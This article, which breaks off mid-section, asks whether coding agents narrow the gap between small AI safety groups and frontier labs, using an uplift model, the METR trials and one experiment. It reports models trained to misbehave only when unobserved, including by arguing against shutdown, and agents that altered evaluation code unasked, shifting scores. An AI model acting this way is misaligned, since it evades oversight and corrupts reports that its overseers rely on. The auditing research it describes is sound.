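# Whether coding agents narrow the engineering gap between small AI safety groups and frontier labs

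## What the engineering gap is and where it came from

AI safety research studies how AI systems come to behave in harmful or unintended ways, and how to detect and prevent this. Much of the field is now empirical. Researchers train language models, test them and inspect their internal workings, all of which takes software. Some of these researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rest work in small safety groups, meaning academic teams, nonprofits and independent researchers, who usually have few or no dedicated engineers. The engineering gap is how much less these groups can build and run than the labs because they have less engineering labour.

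A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps from a written request. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both from 2025, are well-known examples. Small groups and labs can both buy coding agents. Whether the agents narrow the engineering gap depends partly on what engineering a safety experiment involves.

### One experiment from idea to result

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, asked whether a small amount of training can expose a behaviour that a model shows only in rare circumstances. The two lead authors worked at MATS, a programme that pairs newer researchers with experienced mentors. They hypothesised that a model with a hidden behaviour can learn to show it everywhere by training only a small share of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts),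 while a model without the behaviour needs a larger share. Testing this requires models whose hidden behaviours are already known to the experimenter, so the researchers had to make some.

That starts with a data pipeline. The researchers wanted Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Qwen3-8B is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone with the hardware can download, inspect and retrain its parameters. The researchers wrote a prompt with three handwritten examples and sent it repeatedly to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It returned matched scenarios, identical except for the clause about review, with a good answer for one version and a bad answer for the other. Code had to vary the topics, parse the replies, discard malformed ones and add copies with ordinary instructions, so that good behaviour stayed the default. The pipeline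 yielded about 7,200 training examples for each of five behaviours, including endorsing faulty reasoning, leaving out obvious dangers and arguing against being shut down.

The next step is a training script, which loads the model, feeds it the examples and saves the result. The paper used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. It produced ten models, five with a hidden behaviour and five controls without one. Each took roughly two hours to train on a single H100, a data-centre processor (GPU).

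An evaluation harness then puts questions to each model, collects the answers and scores them. The first task here was to show that existing tests fail. Ten known attacks, with 100 answers per attack on each of ten models, produced 10,000 answers, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them against a written rubric. Under these attacks, the rigged models and the controls showed the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates.

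Only now does the method itself come in. The script picks a random fraction *p* of the parameters, trains those alone for 100 steps on 450 blatant examples of one behaviour, and scores fresh answers every ten steps. Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, so the authors divided each score by the score the same model reaches when all its parameters train:

R = e(M<sub>t,p</sub>, D) / e(M<sub>t,1</sub>, D)

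Here e is the judge's score, D the set of examples, and M<sub>t,p</sub> the model after t steps of training on fraction *p*. A final value near 1 means the small fraction was enough.

They repeated this for eight or nine values of *p* across models and behaviours, which came to 993 runs of 14 to 89 minutes each. Job scheduling code saves people from starting each run by hand. It queues runs on rented machines, restarts the ones that crash and files each result under the settings that produced it. Analysis code turns the scores into curves with confidence intervals.

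Training 5% of the parameters separated every rigged model from its control. When the rigged models were compared with one another instead of with controls, the method identified the right behaviour in four of five cases. It failed on laziness, which none of the models learned well. The paper does not establish how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. Two people ran all the experiments, which took about 541 GPU-hours, including tests on larger models. The paper describes the work well, but its declaration of language-model use covers only the models studied and those used as judges, so it gives no evidence about whether agents wrote the code.

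*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of experiment on a much larger scale. It trained 14 hidden behaviours into a 70-billion-parameter model, each in four different ways, producing 56 models. An automated investigator then tried to discover each model's hidden behaviour 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. Repeating that for every design decision was impractical, so *AuditBench* built a second, cheaper test suite for developing the tools.

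### Who did this work before coding agents

Research engineers build and run such software. In 2021 Andy Jones of Anthropic argued in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that experiments on large models had become an engineering problem even at the prototyping stage, with custom software of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines. His test for candidates was whether they could add a feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. He also wrote that the line between researcher and engineer was blurring, noting that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers and that one of Anthropic's purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a communications protocol.

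The post was a recruitment pitch, so its author had a strong reason to stress the shortage. But if an investor-backed company was short of these people, small groups recruiting from the same pool were unlikely to be better off. Their size probably made the shortage worse, because a team of four may need someone who understands distributed systems for only one month a year but has to hire them for the whole year.

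MATS produced the best record of what each kind of organisation lacked just before coding agents arrived. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others, and sorted the talent they wanted into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and adjust as results come in, "connectors" link theory to experiment, and "amplifiers" manage people and projects. Safety teams at labs wanted iterators first and amplifiers second. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators first, then machine-learning engineers. Those with ten to thirty staff wanted amplifiers first, then iterators. For independent researchers the order was iterators, then connectors, though this seems to rest largely on what their funders said.

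Only the smallest organisations named machine-learning engineers in their answer, and they ranked them second. This is weaker support than one might expect for the claim that engineering was the barrier. However, the engineer and iterator categories overlap. In the discussion under the report, a co-author called the research engineer a fairly iterator-like role, and the report lists raw coding speed among the traits of a top iterator. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected in the same discussion that the report undersold engineers, saying that *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the lab's 2024 study of the concepts represented inside one of its models, would have been impossible without them.

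Interviewees raised both money and skill. The smallest organisations were "generally funding-constrained", and someone hired from the general talent pool could need six months or more of training before being useful as an iterator. Labs set a very high bar for software skill because newcomers can be overwhelmed by their large codebases. The report summarises the consensus without giving counts, so it doesn't show how many small groups would have traded a researcher for an engineer. MATS held further interviews in late 2025, after coding agents were on the market.

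### What a coding agent does

A language model on its own only produces text. In a coding agent, a second program, also called a harness, turns some of that text into actions. The harness sends the user's request to the model with a list of tools for actions such as reading a file, editing one or running a command. The model responds with either a reply or a tool call. The harness executes any tool call, adds the result to the running record, and sends the record back to the model. This repeats until the task is complete.

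Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups the steps of this loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, though the phases blend into one another. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes much the same loop for Codex. The Codex harness also has to manage what stays in the record, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

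Verification separates these systems from the autocomplete tools of a few years earlier. Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* describes a shift from writing or overseeing each line to increasingly delegating a task and reviewing the result. The explainer dates the start of fairly reliable, semi-autonomous building of production software to November 2025.

If a researcher asks an agent to build the data pipeline above, the agent can write a script, run it on a few examples, find that some replies won't parse, read the error, add a repair step and run it again. It can write and debug the training script, evaluation harness, job queue and plots the same way, which covers nearly all the code in the experiment.

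The checking is harder to hand over. The method requires a random selection of parameters that stays fixed for the whole run. A script that drew a fresh 5% at each of the 100 steps would finish without an error but would train more than 99% of the parameters by the end. Kane and colleagues found that training too large a fraction eliminates the difference they were trying to measure, so a researcher with this bug might well conclude that the method doesn't work. Liu makes the general point in *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety* that a bug in a safety experiment can be mistaken for a property of the model, while bugs in ordinary software tend to break something visibly.

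In *Automating AI Safety* (2025), researchers who had tried that year's agents reported that the agents made small mistakes with mainstream libraries such as PyTorch but broadly misunderstood niche interpretability packages. The agents also sometimes changed evaluation code without being told to, for instance while fixing a mismatch in data shapes, which shifted the scores. *Automating AI Safety* proposes a ready-made experimental set-up in which the agent may edit only certain files. This would also let a researcher from another field test an idea without building everything first. The models have improved a great deal since, so the error rates are out of date, but researchers still need a way to notice silent errors.

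### Five inputs to an experiment

Engineering labour is one of five things an empirical project needs.

| Input | Meaning | In the example experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering labour | Work of writing, running and repairing software | Data pipeline, training and scoring scripts, job queue, plots |
| Experiment compute | Processor time to train, run or inspect the models under study | About 541 GPU-hours |
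| Model access | Permission and means to query, retrain or look inside a model | Downloadable open-weight models; paid use of Claude as writer and judge |
| Infrastructure | Standing systems and shared code that make the next run cheap | Rented cloud machines, 1.5 terabytes of storage, seven ready-made AuditBench models |
| Research judgement | Choice of question, controls and interpretation | Pairing each rigged model with a control; checking that known attacks fail |

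Coding agents substitute most directly for engineering labour, so a group can pay to run agents instead of hiring some of the engineers it needs. They help much less with access to models. Sheshadri and colleagues generated their training conversations with a "helpful-only" Claude, a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. They worked at Anthropic or had ties to it, mostly through its fellows programme. Even with the best agent, an outsider who rebuilt their pipeline would still have lacked the helpful-only model. But they released their finished models and code, which allowed others, including Kane and colleagues, to use them.

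Infrastructure is largely the product of past engineering labour, so the boundary between the two is blurry. A lab starts each project with a large stock of internal tools, while a small group starts with fewer but can now build new ones with little labour. Judgement is separate from both. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models in several ways because a tool that works on models trained one way may fail on models trained another way. If a group hadn't thought of this, coding agents would only have helped it build a misleading benchmark faster.

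### Absolute gain and relative gap

Coding agents can give a small group an absolute gain, by letting it run experiments it could not staff before, and they can also change the relative gap, which is the ratio of a lab's research output to the group's. Both effects depend on uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's output. If the ratio starts at g, and agents multiply the lab's output by u<sub>L</sub> and the group's by u<sub>S</sub>, the new ratio is g × u<sub>L</sub>/u<sub>S</sub>.

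In an invented example, a small group completes two experiments a year and a lab team completes twenty, a ratio of 10. With agents, the group completes four, including a training experiment it could not have staffed without them, and the lab team completes sixty. The group's absolute output has doubled, but the ratio has risen to 15. Counting experiments is also a crude measure. The group went from no training experiments to one, and if nobody at the lab would have asked the same question, the ratio leaves out most of the agents' value.

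People who expect coding agents to favour outsiders argue that engineering was the main thing outsiders lacked. Most small organisations form around a founder's research vision, as yams and colleagues observed, so they tend to have more ideas than engineers to carry them out. An agent that does roughly the work of one engineer lets a group with none run new types of experiment, while a lab that already employs hundreds mostly gets faster. For work on the scale of the example, the other inputs can mostly be rented or downloaded for free.

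The opposing view is that labs gain as much or more from coding agents. They use the same agents, often earlier and in larger numbers. Their safety teams could also use more engineering, since in the 2024 interviews they had a large backlog of experiments. Labs also have more compute to run the code that agents write, and unreleased models to run it on. Outsiders who can now produce code easily still need compute, model access and a good research question.

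Much of the disagreement is about which input runs short next. The ratio falls if a lab's safety team is already waiting for GPUs, because more code then adds little, and it rises if the team has spare GPUs and a backlog of work. Outsiders also gain little from more code when they lack other inputs, and what they lack depends on the experiment. If a study uses a downloadable 8-billion-parameter model and a few hundred GPU-hours, a small group can do much more once code is quick to write. *Scaling Monosemanticity* examined the inside of a model whose parameters Anthropic had not released, so outsiders could not have started that study however much code they had.

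## Models of how cheaper code changes research output

Making code easier to produce raises research output only as far as the other inputs allow. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that calculates total output from the amount of each input. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used production functions to work out the uplift behind a figure Anthropic had published about its own code. The figure covers a single frontier lab, but anyone can put another team's numbers into the formulas to see when a small safety group would catch up with a lab and when it would fall further behind.

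### From eight times the code to nearly three times the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's average engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount of code merged per person had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as the models worked for longer without help. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The figure is also a mean, so a few very heavy users of agents could account for much of the increase.

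Kwa divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. The simplest production function for two inputs, the Cobb-Douglas function, is

Y = C<sup>β</sup> × N<sup>1−β</sup>

Here Y is research output, C the amount of code, N the amount of everything else, and β the share of working time that went to coding before AI. Suppose agents multiply C by M and do nothing for N. Dividing the new output by the old one leaves the uplift:

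U = M<sup>β</sup>

With β = 0.5 and M = 8, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. This β is roughly the median of the values people told Kwa they found reasonable.

A simpler calculation gives a lower speed-up. If half of a job is coding and coding becomes eight times faster, the job takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 of the old time, a speed-up of 1.78. This assumes that the researcher does the same work as before. In practice, researchers work differently when code is faster to produce, for instance by testing twenty settings instead of spending an afternoon deciding which one to test. The Cobb-Douglas formula accounts for this change.

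A high U is also hard to achieve. An uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as making every researcher twice as fast at everything, including meetings. Doubling the number of researchers would usually help less, because they have to divide the work and keep each other informed.

### Why the estimate hardly depends on substitution

The Cobb-Douglas function builds in one assumption about how well code can stand in for other work. Kwa relaxes it with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

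Y = [βC<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − β)N<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. If σ is below 1, code and other work are complements, so extra code helps little unless the other work also increases, as when a team's agents produce results faster than anyone can interpret them. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and brute-force testing can replace much of the thinking. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas again.

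Nobody knows σ for AI research, and one might expect the answer to depend heavily on it. It doesn't, because Kwa starts from how much code people produced, which already reflects how they chose to spend their time. Let s be the speed-up per hour of coding. If researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, then

U = [βs<sup>σ−1</sup> + (1 − β)]<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup> and M = s<sup>σ</sup> / U<sup>σ−1</sup>

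Once M is 8, every value of σ implies one value of s and one of U:

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If σ is 0.5, extra code soon loses its value and researchers shift most of their time to other work. An eightfold increase in code then implies that agents made each hour of coding 23 times as productive, which also frees a lot of time for other work. If σ is 2, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a speed-up of less than five explains the same increase. The gain in research output is roughly the same in both cases, because the smaller speed-up is offset by the greater value of each extra line of code.

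The close match is partly luck. Near σ = 1, a one-unit rise in σ changes ln U by about β(1 − β)[(ln M)²/2 − ln M], which is zero when M = e², or about 7.39, and Anthropic's 8 is close to that. For a team whose code output has grown fourfold, the formulas give an uplift of 2.14 at σ = 0.5 and 1.87 at σ = 2 (arithmetic), which is still a usable range. At thirtyfold growth, the uplift is 3.5 at σ = 0.5 and 8.5 at σ = 2, so the elasticity will matter a great deal if code output keeps rising.

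The eightfold figure also rules out the most pessimistic view of coding agents. If code and other work had to grow in fixed proportion (σ = 0), someone who used to code half the time could at most double both their output and the amount of code they wrote, however fast coding became. Kwa puts σ at 0.5 or above because he doubts that coding became more than 23 times faster or that Anthropic's contributors now code for less than 17% of their time.

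Uplift depends far more on the time share β than on σ. With M at 8, uplift is 1.87 when β is 0.3 and 4.29 when β is 0.7 (arithmetic). Kwa says he is very unsure of β and that a fuller analysis should vary it. β could easily differ between labs and small groups, because a team without engineers may leave each researcher with more code to write.

He also drops the assumption that agents speed up all code equally. The core of a large experiment probably gains less than a throwaway plotting script. He assumes that when low-stakes code gets faster by a factor of s, high-stakes code gets faster by a factor of only s<sup>1/3</sup>. This lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much coding time originally went to low-stakes code.

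### Reasons to think the uplift is smaller

Kwa's central estimate, after allowing for all this, is about 2.5. He names three problems that could bring the true figure below 2.

Agents may write more lines of code to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle value, 1.83, reduces Anthropic's eightfold growth to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a factor of two. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. His impression is that the newer models are not much wordier than earlier ones.

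Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR now generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency between the tasks in a project, or a complete redo of a project's statistics as a single sanity check. The formulas also assume that researchers allocate their time to get the most research done, but they may spend too much of it writing code with an agent because that can be more fun than the work it displaces.

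Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Nate Rush, whose comment Kwa includes in a footnote, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush says that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real code output has grown by closer to 2.5 times and the argument fails. With M = 2.5, the formula U = M<sup>β</sup> gives an uplift of about 1.6.

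Ryan Greenblatt reached almost the same number without the model. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed about 1.55 for Anthropic, with low confidence. Self-reported speed-ups are higher. Respondents to a METR survey put theirs at around 2, and the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff was about 4, a figure Anthropic also considers somewhat too high. A range of 1.5 to 3 for the lab seems reasonable, but it is wide enough that people who agree on the facts could still disagree about how much has changed.

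These objections matter less when comparing two teams. If agents double the length of everyone's code, the doubling cancels out of the ratio between a lab and a small group, provided both spend the same share of their time coding. So the dispute over Kwa's number is mainly about the absolute gain.

### Adding compute

Uplift as defined so far covers only people's work, and most experiments also need GPUs. To include them, Kwa borrows a rule from Greenblatt:

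R = L<sup>0.55</sup> × E<sup>0.45</sup>

R is the factor by which AI research and development speeds up, L the uplift of the researchers, and E the growth in experiment compute. The rule covers improvements in algorithms but not larger training runs, to which Greenblatt attributes about a third of overall AI progress. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both the researchers' speed and their compute doubles R. With compute fixed, Kwa's researcher uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of only 1.77, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.52. This explains how Kwa can believe in a researcher uplift above 2 while Anthropic says that AI has fallen well short of doubling the pace of its progress.

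The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement. He finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. With compute fixed, they would turn 2.83 into 1.37 or 2.07, depending on the order.

Under this rule, faster researchers can always make up for missing compute, though with diminishing returns. Many people doubt this, arguing that ideas eventually need large experiments. In their view, labour and compute are complements, so a lab that sped up its researchers would end up with them waiting for GPUs.

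*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure which view is right, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. Compute and labor are substitutes if a company's compute per employee grows by more than the change in relative prices, and complements if it grows by less. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

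A second estimate counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so a lab may need experiments near the size of its best models, and those experiments grow as the models do. With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, this means that more labour without more large experiments would add nothing. The same history supports both results because a unit of compute got cheaper while the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

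Neither number deserves much weight. The data on experiment compute rest on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. Their headcounts mix researchers with other staff. When they calculated compute prices differently, the 2.58 fell to 0.89, which is just low enough to make compute and labor complements.

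*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings "inconclusive". It proposes that labs randomly assign extra staff and extra compute to different teams or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they'd make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. As of October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still says only that experiment compute "could be" a strong complement to labour.

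A thought experiment supports the view that labour matters even when compute is fixed. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* imagines a company with the same compute as a normal lab but a fifth of the staff, a fiftieth of the working time, and weaker researchers. The post guesses that the normal lab would need at most about a tenth of its own time to match the slow company's total progress. Most people would probably agree that the slow company does much worse, but their intuitions are not the same kind of evidence as data.

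Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute calculation fits a small safety group whose experiments stay the same size while GPU time gets cheaper, and their near-frontier calculation fits a group whose experiments must grow with the largest models.

### Applying the formulas to a lab and a small group

The inputs in the table below are illustrative, and the results are calculated from them. The last column shows how the two gains change a relative gap that starts at 10.

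| Illustrative case | Group's inputs | Lab's inputs | Group's gain | Lab's gain | New ratio (from 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group spends more of its time coding | β = 0.7, M = 8 | β = 0.5, M = 8 | 4.29 | 2.83 | 6.6 |
| Lab gets more code from its agents | β = 0.5, M = 4 | β = 0.5, M = 8 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 14.1 |
| Lab gets more code, and its compute triples | β = 0.5, M = 4, compute fixed | β = 0.5, M = 8, compute × 3 | 1.46 | 2.90 | 19.8 |

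The group gains in every case. Its gain depends only on its own inputs, so the lab's use of agents can't turn it into a loss unless the lab hires away the group's researchers or publishes the same result first. The figure drops from 2.00 to 1.46 because only the last line applies Greenblatt's rule, under which faster researchers with the same compute achieve less than their full uplift, so the drop isn't a loss either.

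Whether the relative gap narrows depends on inputs that nobody has measured for small safety groups. Their researchers may well spend more of the day coding than lab researchers do, because they have no engineer to hand the work to. But the people who run a small group also write grant applications and look after new staff, and agents help less with those tasks. M could also be lower at a small group if it started using agents later or has less money to spend on them.

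In the last row of the table, most of the widening comes from the lab's extra compute, and the rest comes from coding agents. If the lab's compute had tripled and nobody had used agents, the ratio would still have risen from 10 to 16.4. With Greenblatt's other exponents, the final ratio is 17.7 if labour is weighted more heavily and 23.9 if compute is.

More compute for the lab can also undo the narrowing in the top line. With compute fixed on both sides, Greenblatt's rule gives the group 2.23 and the lab 1.77. The lab then needs 1.66 times its old compute to match the group's 2.23. Kwa has compute tripling every year, and at that rate the lab would catch up in less than six months. That assumes the lab's safety team receives its share of the new GPUs, which it may not.

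Greenblatt chose his exponents with frontier labs in mind, and they probably exaggerate how much compute matters to a small group. Cunningham and colleagues estimate such exponents using a standard result that if a team picks its inputs to get the most for its money, each input's exponent equals its share of the team's costs. The experiment on hidden behaviours that two researchers ran with about 541 GPU-hours almost certainly cost more in their time than in GPU rental. A group that spent 10% of its budget on compute would have exponents of 0.9 for researcher output and 0.1 for compute. Its doubled researcher output would then yield a gain of 1.87 instead of 1.46, and the ratio in the bottom line would be 15.6 instead of 19.8. The standard result doesn't hold for a group that can't buy the compute it wants, since that group may spend almost nothing on GPUs because it has no access to them.

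The formulas, like a count of experiments, leave out the extra value of a type of experiment that the group could never staff before. They can also err in the other direction, because people take on what Tom Cunningham calls Cadillac tasks, which they would never have bothered with when coding took more work, and the uplift on those tasks overstates their value. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the group would have hired an engineer for the experiment if it had had the money.

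### Whether safety research speeds up less than other AI research

The estimates so far describe AI research in general, and safety research may benefit less. One forecaster, after about a week's work, predicted that most areas of research into making AI systems more capable will speed up tenfold before safety research does.

The forecast rests on ratings of five safety areas and five capabilities areas, which blend the forecaster's own scores with those of three AI models. Each area was scored from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make research easier to speed up, such as short tasks, clear feedback and little dependence on compute. The weighted averages were 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities, but the two groups' scores overlap. Tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and AI control (5.78), which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, both scored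 higher than improvements to pre-training (5.37). Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04.

Nearly all of the 1.24-point overall difference between capabilities and safety areas comes from feedback. Researchers can see at once whether a change made training more efficient, but a model that seems more honest may only have learned to hide its lies better. Safety areas averaged 3.4 on feedback and capabilities areas 7.5. If safety had scored as well, the overall difference would have shrunk to 0.06 (our calculation). Safety areas scored much higher on compute, 8.1 against 4.5, meaning that they depend on it less, which is good for small groups with few GPUs.

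The forecaster warns that the result is sensitive to the weights. The forecast also compares fields, while the engineering gap is between organisations. A lab's safety team has the same trouble with feedback as an outside group, so the forecast gives no reason to expect the ratio between them to change. If it is right, both could do more research than before and still fall behind the models they are meant to make safe.

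There isn't much evidence on whether this is already happening. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) agrees that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, but says it is unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety and other teams. It recommends that companies start tracking any difference with staff surveys and separate evaluations.

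Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) partly answers the forecast. Poor feedback also slows the automation of capabilities research and many other valuable kinds of work, so companies have good reason to work on the problem. Much alignment research also resembles ordinary empirical science, where people have a decent record of telling good work from bad. Carlsmith cautions that mistakes in other fields may matter less and that the solutions may arrive too late to help.

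*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that because training rewards agents for work that reviewers accept, the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. A small group with two people to check everything is poorly equipped to find these mistakes, but a lab whose agents produce far more work per reviewer may do no better.

### Whether structural barriers matter more than labour

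*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that structural barriers are the main obstacle to useful automated alignment research, which depends on building institutional capacity. The paper criticizes the plan to have AI systems do alignment research. What it calls the "big" version assumes that only the capability of AI systems limits this research, so the research will speed up as the systems become more dangerous. Some forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will take place in a critical period of six to twelve months.

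If that's correct, coding agents remove a lesser obstacle but not the main one. In Kwa's formulas, institutional capacity would be part of N, the work that agents don't speed up, and code would be a poor substitute for it. Labs presumably have more of this capacity than a team of four, so the relative gap could widen even if everyone used the same agents equally well.

But the claim the paper targets is ambitious, and a small group can benefit from agents even if that claim is false. The group only needs to have some experiments that it could run if it had the code. Even in the extreme case where code can't replace any other work, the formulas imply that a researcher who used to spend half their time coding could produce up to twice as much.

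Some evidence also suggests that agents can make progress on safety problems when the results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), published by Anthropic, agents looked for ways to reduce ten known alignment failures, such as deception. Their best methods beat ideas from experienced safety researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The paper cautions that the results cover only failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and that researchers at frontier labs might have done better than the 28 people in the comparison.

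The paper also notes that the benchmarks need fresh curation for each model, because more capable models find the old tasks easy. Someone has to do this curation before the agents can start. It is partly engineering, which agents make cheaper, and partly deciding what counts as safe behaviour. A small group could do it without a lab's compute if it has people with the judgement it requires.

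## Trials, transcripts and surveys of the speed-up

Kwa inferred uplift from the amount of code people merged. METR has also tried to measure it more directly. It first timed people working with and without AI. When that became difficult, it analysed records of agent sessions and ran a survey. Some of this evidence covers METR's own staff, who work on AI safety outside the labs.

### The 2025 trial

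*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A typical project had over a million lines of code.

Before each task, developers predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they were free to use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes that reviewers asked for.

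Most earlier studies had found gains, but many of them measured things that AI can inflate, such as lines of code or the number of separate changes. Others used artificial tasks. One found a 56% speed-up for writing a very basic web server, which is the sort of program that models see often in training. Becker and colleagues had developers define each task before the coin flip, so a wordier solution didn't count as more work. They then estimated

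S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

where E is the average. S came out at +19%, meaning that the developers took longer when they could use AI. They had predicted a saving of 24%, and after the study they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. They were therefore wrong by 39 percentage points about their own work. Experts in economics and machine learning did worse, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

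Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They stress that many of these are specific to the study's setting, and that the result doesn't mean AI is useless elsewhere or that later models won't help.

The 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2025 it was weak evidence about small safety groups, because the trial's developers were maintaining huge projects they knew well, while a safety researcher may just need a training script for one paper. Becker and colleagues note that earlier work tends to find that less experienced workers gain more from AI. If that applies here, a researcher with little engineering background would gain more than a veteran engineer at a lab, whose large codebase and high standards look more like the trial's. That would narrow the relative gap, but nobody has run the trial on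 either group.

The 2025 trial's finding that developers misjudged how much time AI saved them has held up better. Most later evidence relies on people's own estimates of the time saved, and the trial gives reason to distrust those estimates, even from experts.

### Why the follow-up gave no reliable figure

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. It eventually covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that the data gave an unreliable signal and that it was redesigning the study.

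| Trial and participants | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the results alone don't establish that AI sped developers up. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than measured, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were the most likely to be missing from the data.

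Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial couldn't measure AI's effect on the tasks that developers held back. Another developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

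Coding agents also made task times harder to measure. Developers would start an agent on one task, work on something unrelated until it finished, and then struggle to say how long the first task had taken. Some also said that their finished work differed between conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote, so the times being compared were not always for equivalent work.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing data might matter. The reanalysis filled in deliberately high values and got a speed-up of about 20%, which it says is not a best guess. METR points out that the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that minority may include the heaviest users of agents.

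METR has described the result with different degrees of confidence. In its February announcement, it called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement since early 2025. In *Progress Report* (2026), a short summary of the same period, it wrote that the data suggest recent models "cause material acceleration". The announcement's caution is better supported, because the case for a material speed-up rests mostly on what developers told METR and not on the measured times.

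A trial comparing safety researchers inside and outside labs would face the same refusals. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to join.

### Time savings from agent transcripts

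Every agent session leaves a transcript of what the user asked and what the agent did. METR tested whether these records could serve as a cheaper substitute for a trial, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026. For each person and day, the study calculated a time savings factor:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

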